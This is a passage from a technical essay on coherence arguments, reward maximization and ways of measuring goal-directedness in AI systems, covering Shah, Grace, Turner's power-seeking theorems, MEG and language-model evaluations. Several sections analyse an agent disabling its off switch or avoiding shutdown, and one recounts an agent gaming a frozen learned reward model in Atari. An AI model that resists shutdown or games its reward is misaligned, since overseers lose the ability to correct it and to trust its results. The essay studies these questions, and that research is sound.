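The two rooms provide a simpler case. An agent that follows policy 22 maximizes the indicator reward for policy 22, so nothing looks wrong from outside. But suppose the agent stores the sample reward from the first section and uses it to evaluate its plans. It will find that policy 12 has a higher value than policy 22, and it will switch. This agent's preferences are consistent, and it followed policy 22 by mistake. Its reason for switching is still internal, and can't be inferred from the indicator reward.

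Grace describes three ways coherence can influence what kinds of agents exist: agents may correct themselves, designers or selection processes may correct them, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace then hypothesizes that an agent that becomes more coherent will probably keep preferences close to its original ones. If it was willing to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin. Grace's second hypothesis is that the agent will waste less effort working against itself, so it will pursue whatever it favours more forcefully. If both hypotheses are right, becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed in Shah's informal sense, and very few agents will turn into twitching robots.

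Grace supports these hypotheses with examples but calls them plausible, not proven. The size of the effect is unknown. Grace points out that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. In the Allais paradox, for example, many people violate the independence axiom across a pair of choices between gambles. But designers can change software much faster than evolution changes people.

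Coherence arguments also don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences, Grace concedes, although its makers may still want to correct behaviour that conflicts with their own preferences. It isn't clear what would count as a preference inside a machine. Grace suggests that it may be an internal feature that tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. That definition is partly behavioural, and if a preference is merely whatever fits an agent's behaviour, the indicator reward qualifies. Grace responds with an example of two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit and talk, while the couple in the other can't agree on where to go. Neither car is moving, but there is a real difference between them, and the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument. The example makes it plausible that internal preferences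 exist, but it doesn't explain how to recognize them in an AI system.

Shah and Grace can both be right. Grace agrees that an agent could be coherent without seeming goal-directed, but disagrees with readers who conclude that coherence is therefore irrelevant to what advanced AI will be like.

### Goals as a way of predicting

Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), proposes a different link between utility and goals. You can always describe a system as maximizing expected utility, but doing so is only sometimes a good idea. On this proposal, a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximizer is your best way to predict it.

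"Best" may mean that the prediction takes the least effort. Someone playing against a chess program could work out its next move by following its code with pencil and paper, but it is much quicker to ask what move would help it win. "Best" may also mean that the description is the shortest. Fernandez compares two computer programs that predict the twitching robot. One just prints "twitch" repeatedly. The other models the whole world, considers everything the robot might do, and picks the behaviour with the highest utility, using a utility function that assigns 1 to the consequences of the actual twitching. Both make the same predictions, but the second program is far longer. The robot therefore isn't goal-directed on this definition, even though it perfectly maximizes a utility function.

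The same is true of policy 12. "Action 1 on the left, action 2 on the right" describes it completely, and adding an indicator reward and a procedure for maximizing it only makes the description longer.

Shah replied that if the definition were used to argue that AI is dangerous, the same argument would apply to laptops. Many people without technical knowledge find it easiest to predict their laptops by treating them as if they wanted something, but they needn't fear that their laptops will take over the world. This objection works best against the version based on effort, because effort depends on what the observer knows. The version based on length doesn't depend on the observer, though it depends somewhat on the choice of programming language. One can also answer that a system becomes dangerous only if the best model of it describes a powerful optimizer, which would exclude laptops and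 mice.

To apply the definition to a proposed AI system, we still have to work out what the system would do and compare that with what various maximizers would do. Anyone who can do this could probably skip the definition and check directly whether the system would deceive people or resist being switched off.

### Training that grades outcomes

Other defenders of the coherence argument appeal to the way developers train AI. Reinforcement learning usually grades an agent on what it achieves, such as whether its program passes the tests. An agent that keeps paying to swap tea for juice, juice for coffee and coffee for tea will lose money and get lower grades than one that keeps its tea. A utility function over histories can assign high utility to these circular trades, but training would not produce an agent with that function, because the trades would lower its grades. Natural selection also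 works against such waste, which may be why animals mostly behave as if they had a stable ranking of what they want. On this view, Shah's objection relies on utility functions that no realistic training process would leave in place.

The usual answer is that this is a legitimate but different argument. It relies on a separate premise, that the agent cares about outcomes, and training is the reason to believe this. Given that premise, the theorems help describe how a capable agent would behave. Without it, a perfectly competent agent might have a harmless preference, such as acting at random and never planning ahead. The premise may well be true, since developers already use a great deal of training that grades results, and commercial competition gives them reasons to use more. But these are claims about developers and training methods, so evidence about either can count against them.

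This disagreement is partly about what "coherence argument" means. Some people use the term to include the claims about training, while others use it only for what follows from an agent's own preferences. Shah's objection applies only to the narrower use.

The wood-carrying errand from the previous section requires action 1 in both rooms, so training that grades completed errands will favour policy 11 over the other three stationary policies. The resulting agent might care about getting wood into the machine, or it might have only a habit of taking action 1. Both kinds of agent get full marks in training, but they will behave differently if someone swaps the two actions and tells the agent. An agent that cares about the errand will change what it does, and one with only the habit won't. If training includes both arrangements, the habit fails half the time and training will select against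 it. The case for expecting AI to care about outcomes is therefore stronger when training is more varied.

Bales reaches a similar view from studying formal models. Bales suggests that finding out what kind of goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

### Four mistaken inferences

The debate over Shah's essay is about the claim that every behaviour maximizes some reward, and does not involve the 2021 theorem about Markov reward. Someone who knows both results can easily draw conclusions that neither supports. Policy 12 is a counterexample to each of the four conclusions below.

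Every behaviour maximizes some reward, but this doesn't imply that advanced AI will be a dangerous maximizer. An agent that follows policy 12 maximizes that policy's indicator reward, and it only walks back and forth. Its behaviour can maximize a reward without the agent choosing its actions because they increase that reward. The difference would show if the agent met something new, such as a switch that turned it off. An agent that merely follows policy 12 would have no reason to disable the switch. An agent that chose its actions in order to collect 1 for every step that matches policy 12 would have a reason if its discount factor were close to 1, because disabling the switch would let it collect rewards for longer, even if it missed a few while doing so.

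Shah rejects this inference, noting that it would make every behaviour catastrophic. According to Fernandez, it would also apply to every object in the universe, including bottle caps, since each one perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards whatever it does. The coherence argument, which people have made in print, is better. It is meant to show that a superintelligent agent will avoid certain mistakes that other agents make, whereas any agent, superintelligent or not, maximizes an indicator reward for its own behaviour.

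Every behaviour maximizes some reward, but not every reward, so the claim that a system maximizes a particular reward can be false. Suppose someone claims that an agent maximizes a reward of 1 for action 2 in either room and 0 for action 1. Only policy 22 does so. If the agent follows policy 12, its first action shows that the claim is false. Only the claim that a system maximizes some reward, with no limit on what that reward may depend on, is compatible with every behaviour.

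Shah makes a restricted form of this inference, calling it "vacuous" to say that an AI maximizes expected utility when the utility function comes from observing the AI's behaviour. But Shah expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that an agent can store must be fairly simple. Grace's reconstruction of Shah's argument includes a broader step, that maximizing expected utility implies nothing about what behaviour we might observe. Grace rejects that step as a false inference.

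A task can lack a Markov reward even when every policy it accepts maximizes one. The XOR task, which accepts policies 12 and 21, has no Markov reward, but each of these policies is uniquely optimal under its own indicator reward. Anyone doing the task follows one of them, and so behaves in a way that maximizes some Markov reward. The existence of such tasks therefore doesn't show that some behaviours maximize no reward, or that the triviality objection fails.

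A similar conclusion is true for a different reason. The alternating policy from the earlier sections needs memory, so no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal. This still doesn't answer Shah, whose utility function may depend on the whole history. That would require a reason why an agent's utility function shouldn't depend on the past, which the 2021 theorem doesn't provide. Shah, Fernandez and Grace all published before the theorem, so none of them could have drawn this inference from it. The inference has no known advocate, but it seems to tempt people who read the two literatures together.

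An agent can have a coherent goal even if no Markov reward expresses its task. Suppose an agent follows policy 12 because it is trying to do the XOR task, and it would be equally satisfied with policy 21. Its goal can be represented by a history-dependent reward of 1 whenever the two actions differ. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of these rewards satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it is coherent in the sense used in coherence arguments. It violates only the fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues add to obtain a Markov reward. Inferring that the agent has no coherent goal because its task has no Markov reward wrongly assumes that coherence requires this fifth axiom.

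Some tasks without a Markov reward conflict with the original four axioms. For example, the limit on expected safety conflicts with independence. An agent with that goal is incoherent by the standard of those axioms because its preferences violate independence. The lack of a Markov reward isn't enough to show that an agent is incoherent.

This is another tempting inference that no one seems to have drawn in print. The closest example is a joke in Grace's essay, in which an airline boasts of having exploited a traveller who paid to go to Paris and paid again to come back. The boast would be fair only if a traveller's preferences could not depend on the journey so far.

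We can't tell from watching the agent follow policy 12 whether it is pursuing the XOR task or just taking a fixed action in each room. To find out, we could force it to take action 2 on the left once and see what it does next. An agent with the XOR goal will then take action 1 on the right, to keep the two actions different, while an agent with the indicator reward for policy 12 will take action 2, as it always does there.

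## Which restrictions make "it maximizes a reward" informative

The statement that an agent maximizes some reward is informative only if some behaviour would make it false. Requiring the reward to be Markov doesn't rule out any deterministic stationary policy, because each one maximizes its own indicator reward, which is Markov. Researchers have therefore tried limiting what the reward may depend on, or favouring rewards that are typical or simple. Each of these restrictions gives the statement some content but excludes or discounts some goals that people really have.

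### Rewards that depend only on the state

In the two-room environment, every policy earns the same return under a state-only reward, so we learn nothing about the agent from knowing that it maximizes one. Suppose instead that the agent can choose in each room to stay or move to the other room. It starts in the left room, and γ = 1/2. Let the reward be x for each step in the left room and y for each step in the right room.

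An agent that always moves receives x, y, x, y and so on, which is worth 4/3 × x + 2/3 × y. There are three cases:

- If x > y, staying in the left room forever is worth 2x, which is more by 2/3 × (x − y).
- If x < y, moving once and then staying in the right room is worth x + y, which is more by 1/3 × (y − x).
- If x = y, every policy has the same value.

Always moving is therefore never uniquely optimal, and it is optimal only when the two rooms have the same reward. The same holds for any other discount factor above 0. If an agent always moves, we can reject the claim that it maximizes a state-only reward that differs between the rooms. But if the reward may depend on the action, a reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying makes always moving uniquely optimal.

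Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) note the same fact about neighbouring states in a larger environment in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The restriction also excludes more policies as the environment grows. If an agent in one of four rooms can move to any other room or stay put, there are 4⁴ = 256 deterministic stationary policies. A state-only reward can make only four of them uniquely optimal from every room, the ones that go straight to one particular room and stay there.

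Making the reward depend only on the state makes sense for goals about how the world is. Someone who wants a clean kitchen usually doesn't mind which movements clean it. But a night watchman's goal is to keep checking two rooms, and always moving between them is a good way to do that. A state-only reward can't represent this goal if the state is just the watchman's location.

We can fix this if the state also records the time since the watchman last checked each room. But if we can add to the state freely, we can also add the agent's last action. We can then give a reward of 1 in every state the agent reached by moving. This reward depends only on the state, and it makes always moving uniquely optimal. The restriction to state-only rewards is informative only if we define the state before we look at the behaviour.

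### Rewards that depend only on the final state

The toy coherence theorem uses a stronger restriction. It concerns a deterministic environment that stops at a fixed time T, where only the state at time T can have a nonzero reward. A policy may depend on the time step as well as the state, and it counts as optimal only if it does as well as possible from every state at every step. According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if all final states have the same reward.

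The proof works backwards from the final step. A state at an earlier step is worth as much as the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Suppose the agent could go to either A or B from two different states, and it goes to A from one and to B from the other. If both choices are optimal, A and B must be equally good, and so must the final states that the policy reaches from them. A cycle of choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, also requires equal values. If these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value. Otherwise, we can rank the groups of connected final states in an order that fits the agent's choices, and the policy is optimal for that ranking.

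In the stay-or-move environment with three choices before the end, an agent that always stays finishes in the room where it starts, although it could have finished in the other. If always staying is optimal, each room must be at least as good as the other, so the rooms are equally good. A similar argument applies to always moving. A policy passes the test if its last choice leads to the same room from both rooms. Its earlier choices don't matter, because the agent can still reach either room with its last choice. Half of the 4³ = 64 policies pass.

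The theorem depends on setting the earlier rewards to 0. Suppose finishing in the right room is worth 1/2 more than finishing in the left, but each choice to stay earns 1. Always staying is then uniquely optimal, because a single move loses 1 and can gain at most 1/2. In general, if earlier rewards can depend on actions, we can reward any policy's actions enough to outweigh everything that comes later. The theorem is therefore informative only about an agent that acts now to bring about a later state.

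Many worries about AI involve goals of this kind, where a system plans for a distant outcome regardless of how it gets there. But the restriction excludes goals that depend on the path taken. For example, a sightseeing bus ends its tour where it began, so if only its final position counts, taking the tour is no better than staying parked. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see the full state. The proof fails if the agent has only partial information, because the value of its position then depends on what it believes.

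### Typical rewards

Turner and colleagues allow any state-only reward function and ask what is optimal for most of them. They consider all permutations of a reward function, meaning all the ways of reassigning its values among the states. A result holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever function they start with, it holds for at least as many of these permutations as it fails for. This definition doesn't assume that rewards come from a particular probability distribution.

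Turner and colleagues define a state's power as, roughly, how well an agent can do from that state on average over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in its state or move to another and stay there, and γ is close to 1, the state's power is about 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an action is optimal for most reward functions if it keeps a copy of all the options another action offers.

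One example from Turner and colleagues has four states in which the agent can remain forever, one of which represents shutdown. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should choose shutdown only if it has the highest reward of the four. Turner and colleagues prove that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the permutations of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this bound to three quarters, as one would expect if each of the four states were equally likely to have the highest reward.

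These results depend heavily on what the reward is allowed to look at. Imagine an agent with two buttons and a lamp that shows which button it pressed last. If it presses button 1 first, it shuts down, and the lamp stays dark whatever it presses afterwards. If it presses button 2 first, it keeps working. Either way, it then makes ten more presses. Suppose that no two possibilities have the same reward:

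| What the reward depends on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after survival | Permutations that favour survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp at the end | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Everything the lamp has shown | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| Every button the agent has pressed | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

In the second row, survival is almost always better because it allows 2¹⁰ different sequences of lights. In the third row, this advantage disappears because different presses after shutdown still get different rewards, even though they have no effect on the world. If we choose a reward of this kind at random, the optimal behaviour will look like random button-pressing.

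Indicator rewards for policies with memory belong in the third row. Maximizing a reward therefore doesn't by itself imply a tendency to avoid shutdown. That tendency also requires the reward to depend on what happens in the world instead of on the agent's actions.

Counting permutations is a reasonable way to think about a reward when we know nothing else about it. But as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, some permutations are more likely than others, and designers usually try to specify a good reward. A designer might want an agent that brings about some result but never disables its own off switch. The designer could give 0 to any history in which the agent has disabled the switch, and score every other history by its final state. This goal is short and useful, but it depends on the agent's past actions, so theorems about state-only rewards don't cover it unless the state records whether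 the agent has disabled the switch.

The 2019 theorems also apply only to optimal policies in finite environments. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize, but trained systems are rarely optimal, and a system trained with a reward may not end up pursuing it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems support the claim that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

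### Simple rewards

Another approach allows every reward but gives more weight to simple ones. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can explain a system either mechanically or as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. They compare describing a system as a "device", which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, with describing it as an "agent", which has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. They begin with equal odds and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour.

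In the most general version of the method, a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ). A stone counts as a device, because Newton's laws predict its curved path and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. A neural network trained to play Go is easier to describe as an agent. Even if it only reacts to the current board, describing it mechanically requires a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

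This weighting gives indicator rewards little advantage, because each one contains the whole policy and so is no simpler than the device description. The planner is fixed in advance, unlike in Mindermann and Armstrong's argument.

Orseau and colleagues tested a simplified version in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description had one of just four goals, one for each balloon. A device chose its next move from its last move and what was directly in front of it. The results were:

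| Behaviour | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device, at odds of over 200 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent, at odds of about 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 were enough | Agent, at odds of nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it met a wall | Device, with near certainty |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 0.92 |

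The slow route gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon was hard to reach. In another test, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. It counted as an agent if the model allowed goals to change along the way; otherwise, the device description fitted better.

The list of possible goals matters just as much for the system that ran in circles. It might have been a guard on patrol, but patrolling wasn't one of the four goals. Allowing all computable goals would fix this but make the comparison less decisive. Orseau and colleagues note that a device description can always include a general planner and a goal, which adds only a fixed number of bits. Conversely, an indicator reward turns any device into an agent, also for a fixed number of extra bits. They also consider a version that penalizes devices for computing time but doesn't penalize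 agents for planning. Everything may then look like an agent, so they suggest giving goals a lower weight to compensate.

Favouring simplicity is standard scientific practice and helps predict what a system will do next. But real goals can be complicated. An accurate description of what a person wants for their children, for example, may be very long, and a method that favours short descriptions may produce a simpler one that is wrong.

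### Counting the rewards that a policy maximizes

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy at random. One is to pick a policy directly, with each equally likely. The other is to pick a reward at random and then find an optimal policy for it. Their basic measure of a policy's goal-directedness is

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

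so a policy scores above 1 if it is optimal for an unusually large share of rewards.

The stay-or-move environment shows how much this depends on the kind of reward. Let γ = 1/2, draw every reward independently and uniformly from the same range, and require the policy to be optimal from both rooms. Each policy has a probability of 1/4 under direct sampling. The scores are:

| Policy | Reward on states | Reward on transitions |
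|---|---|---|
| Go to the left room and stay there | 2 | 1.15 |
| Go to the right room and stay there | 2 | 1.15 |
| Always move | 0 | 1.15 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.56 |

With rewards on states, one of the first two policies is always optimal, and each is optimal half the time. Rewards on transitions can give each of the four possible steps its own value, so every policy is optimal for some rewards. Always moving then scores exactly as high as heading for a particular room.

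Xu and Rivera's formal definition uses rewards on transitions. To avoid contrived rewards, they also consider sparse ones, which are nonzero for only some transitions. Requiring sparsity doesn't necessarily exclude always moving. If the only reward is 1 for going from left to right, the agent has to return to the left room before it can collect the reward again, so always moving is optimal. The justification for sparse rewards is that they are a rough substitute for simple ones. They suit goals such as delivering a parcel, but favouring them gives a low weight to goals that matter at every moment, such as driving smoothly.

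Calculating G exactly is difficult in large environments, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess whether a policy was made by optimizing a random reward or was itself chosen at random. If both methods are equally common and the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from a random reward, then G = p/(1 − p). They tested this on deterministic environments with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies made by optimizing a reward did so less often than random ones, and they tended to pass through states with more exits.

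The results in a simulated taxi environment were inconclusive. In one test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each trained policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops. They wanted to make the policies incoherent by John Wentworth's definition, under which a policy is coherent if it fits some long-term value with no immediate payoffs. The classifiers gave the altered policies about the same scores as before, so they hadn't learned to detect coherence in Wentworth's sense.

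### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. The researcher first chooses some target variables, such as whether a mouse gets a piece of cheese, and a utility function that depends on them. The researcher then works out what behaviour the goal predicts.

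A goal doesn't predict one particular policy, because agents can be good or bad at pursuing it. For each level of expected utility that an agent could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies have the form

π̂(a | s) = exp(βU(s, a)) / Σ exp(βU(s, a′)), summed over all actions a′

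where U(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in situation s. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably.

The score of a policy π compares the best of these predictions with random guessing. If the agent has k actions to choose from at each step, then

MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π̂(aₜ | sₜ) − log(1/k))]

The maximum is over the policies π̂ that the goal predicts, the sum is over all the agent's decisions, and the expectation is over what happens when the agent follows π.

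In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where it is and goes towards it with probability 0.8. Let the utility be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction has β = log 2, which also gives a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

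0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50

Random guessing gives log(1/2) ≈ −0.69, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0 + 0.69 = 0.69, while one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they note that one could give these cases a minus sign.

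Adding a constant to the utility function or multiplying it by a nonzero constant doesn't change the score. An agent that can't affect the target variables always scores 0. The highest possible score is log k for each decision, so longer tasks allow higher scores. An agent reaches this maximum if its policy is uniquely optimal for the utility function.

If the goal is unknown, the score is the highest that any utility function in a chosen class can give. The class must exclude indicator rewards, because every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal under its own indicator reward and would therefore get the top score. MacDermott and colleagues point out this problem and solve it by making utility depend only on variables other than the agent's actions, such as the states the agent visits.

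We can see the difference in the stay-or-move environment. Suppose the agent makes ten choices, and the utility of each choice depends on the room it leads to, with each room's utility staying the same throughout. The maximum score is 10 × log 2 ≈ 6.93.

| Policy | Utility of rooms only | Indicator rewards allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left room | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Move to the right room, then stay | 6.93 | 6.93 |
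| Always move | 0 | 6.93 |
| Toss a fair coin each time | 0 | 0 |

An agent that always moves chooses the right room five times and the left room five times. A preference for either room predicts half of these choices better and the other half worse, so neither preference predicts them better than random guessing. If we allow any reward on states and actions, every stochastic stationary policy has a reward that predicts its probabilities exactly, for the same reason that a penalty for departing from a reference policy can make a stochastic policy uniquely optimal. The score then has nothing to do with goals and measures only how far the agent's choices are from random.

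MacDermott and colleagues exclude actions because they think of pursuing a goal as having a certain effect on the environment. This fits the mouse, but not a dancer who wants to perform certain steps or someone who wants never to lie, whatever the consequences, because those goals are about the actions themselves. The measure can also miss a goal if the researcher chooses the wrong target variables, so a low score isn't evidence that the agent has no goals.

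### Experiments with the measure

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner without falling off a cliff along the top row. At each step, wind has a 0.3 probability of pushing the agent one square further up than its action would. The reward is 10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other.

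In the first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied the probability ε that an agent acted at random at each step, rather than taking the best action, from 0.1 to 0.9. The score for the environment's own reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and about 0.01 at ε = 0.9. When they used a neural network to search for the utility function over states that best explained the behaviour, the corresponding scores were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09.

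The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for an agent that takes the best action at least nine times out of ten. A likely reason is that the measure is based on the assumption that serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones. These agents made serious mistakes, such as stepping towards the cliff, as often as minor ones.

The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal over more squares:

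| Squares in the goal | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal, because more policies succeed at it. The scores for the actual reward fit this, apart from a small rise at the end. In the top row, the second column is lower than the first, which should not happen if the search finds the best function. The search can miss that function, so its scores are only lower bounds.

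The second column stays high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares explains their behaviour better than the reward they were optimal for. The measure therefore attributes a narrower goal to the agents than the one their designer specified.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, regard this kind of ambiguity as a general problem. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and it may want to eat now or later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result always depends on how the researcher models the agent and its possible goals. They also object that if there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue it as any other. MEG gives every mouse in that maze a score of 0,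 which is reasonable if we read the score as a measure of evidence. Choosing between broad and narrow goals is a harder problem. Testing the mouse in new situations, such as with bread instead of cheese, can help, but MEG measures only how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations observed.

### Goals in language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid searching through possible goals by considering only one, the task in the prompt. They ask whether a model uses its full abilities to achieve it. Let R be the model's average result on the task, R₀ the average result of acting at random, and R* the result they would expect if the model made full use of its abilities. Then

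goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has random error. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model can estimate the height of a single block when that is its only task. They then use its errors to simulate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random towers average 14 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm and the simulation gives 17 cm, the model scores 2/3. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its ability allows.

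Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their full abilities, even with only three to five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was one part of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

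Because this method fixes the goal in advance, a model can clearly fail the test, and we can't use an indicator reward to count that failure as success. But the test can't identify any other goal the model may have. A model that stops measuring early would get a low score whether it was careless or very effectively pursuing a goal of finishing quickly.

Xu and Rivera make a different assumption in their experiment with a language model. They trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, scoring some on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on one or ten random tokens per sequence. A classifier using the models' internal activity could tell these versions apart, even after training on a different set of maths problems. Xu and Rivera treat training on few tokens as similar to having a sparse reward. But the classifier detects how a model was trained, and concluding that the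 model has a goal takes a further step.

With MEG, a researcher could search more widely for goals, but would have to choose target variables other than the model's text. The text is the model's action, so if utility can be any function of it, any model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt gets the top score.

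## What the two results say about specifying tasks by reward

Researchers measuring goal-directedness look for a reward that explains given behaviour, while a designer starts with a task and looks for a reward that will produce the right behaviour. A suitable reward always exists for a single policy but may not exist for a set or ranking of policies. Both facts are useful to the designer, but it is easy to conclude too much from either.

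### A proof that a suitable reward exists

Leike and colleagues propose teaching AI systems what people want through reward modelling. A user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns a reward function from that feedback, and the agent trains on the learned reward. They hope this will solve a range of problems, including agents that resist being switched off, cause irreversible side effects or cheat when nobody is watching.

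They justify this ambition with the "simple existence proof" mentioned earlier. H is the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If H isn't empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy produce a history in H with probability 1. In their example, the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H.

The proof needs slightly more than the paper states. At least one policy must be certain to stay in H, because no reward can keep the agent there if chance can push it out whatever it does. If some episodes last longer than others, the agent might also risk leaving H for the chance of a longer run of rewards. We can prevent this with a penalty of 1 the first time the history leaves H and a reward of 0 at all other times. Every policy that is certain to stay in H then has value 0, and every other policy has a negative value.

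With these repairs the argument is correct, but it works for any set of histories that an agent can be sure of staying in, including sets in which the agent does nothing. It answers the objection that no reward function could be good enough, but doesn't show that reward modelling is better than other methods. Someone who could recognize the members of H could also use H to select demonstrations or block actions that lead out of it.

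The 2021 theorem on Markov reward doesn't contradict the proof that every behaviour maximizes some reward, because the reward in that proof may depend on the whole history. The theorem does apply when a reward model's only input is the current state. For example, no Markov reward makes all the acceptable policies in the XOR task optimal and no others.

Leike and colleagues list what their proof leaves open. The reward model may be too small to represent the right reward, may need too much feedback to learn it, or may generalize badly to new situations. They point out that even a lookup table could learn the reward with unlimited data from the right situations, so the difficulty is learning it from a practical amount. They also reproduce a 2018 experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it, and the agent's score under the model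 rose while its real game score collapsed.

Finally, the agent may not find an optimal policy even if the reward is right. The proof covers only optimal policies, so it does not show how a nearly optimal agent will behave.

### A walk past a fire

Suppose a robot has to walk ten steps along a path beside a fire. At each step it can walk forward, hop forward or veer into the fire, which destroys it and ends the episode. Hopping looks odd but is harmless. The table compares the 0/−1 indicator reward for walking all the way with a graded reward that gives −1 for a hop and −100 for veering into the fire. There is no discounting.

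| What the robot does | Indicator reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walks all the way | 0 | 0 |
| Hops once | −1 | −1 |
| Hops twice | −2 | −2 |
| Turns into the fire | −1 | −100 |

The indicator reward penalizes a harmless hop as much as turning into the fire, and it penalizes two hops more. Both rewards make walking all the way uniquely optimal, so this matters only when training doesn't find the best policy. Suppose training stops a little short, leaving one robot that hops with probability 0.01 at each step and another that turns into the fire with probability 0.01 at each step. Under the indicator reward, the hopping robot has a value of −0.1. The other burns on 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% of its walks, so its value is about −0.096, which is slightly higher because a robot makes no more mistakes after it burns. Under the graded reward, the hopping robot's value is still −0.1, but the other's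 is about −9.6.

The repaired reward for staying in H has a similar weakness. Without discounting, a policy's value is minus the probability that it ever leaves H. An agent whose value is within 0.01 of the best possible therefore leaves H in at most one run in a hundred. This limits how often the agent goes wrong, but not how badly it behaves when it does.

A designer who expects imperfect training therefore needs a reward that ranks the mistakes, and some rankings have no Markov reward. The ranking of mistakes in the table has one, but a small change to the task can rule it out. Suppose that walking all the way and hopping all the way are equally good, but changing gait halfway strains the robot's joints. If the state is just the robot's position, then for any Markov reward

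V(all walking) + V(all hopping) = V(walk, then hop) + V(hop, then walk)

The two steady gaits can't both have higher values than the two mixed ones unless the designer adds the robot's last gait to the state.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues give a procedure that finds a Markov reward for a task whenever one exists in a given environment. It uses the formula V(π) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a) from the first section. The environment and the policy determine μ, so only the rewards are unknown. Each requirement that one policy be better than another is therefore a linear inequality in the rewards, and linear programming can solve many such inequalities at once.

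For a set of acceptable policies under the strict criterion, the steps are:

1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. Calculate μ for every acceptable policy and every fringe policy.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require this value to be higher than the value of each fringe policy by at least ε.
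5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible, within a fixed range such as 0 to 1. (Without a fixed range, doubling every reward would double ε.)
6. If the largest ε is above 0, these rewards express the task. If it is 0, no Markov reward does.

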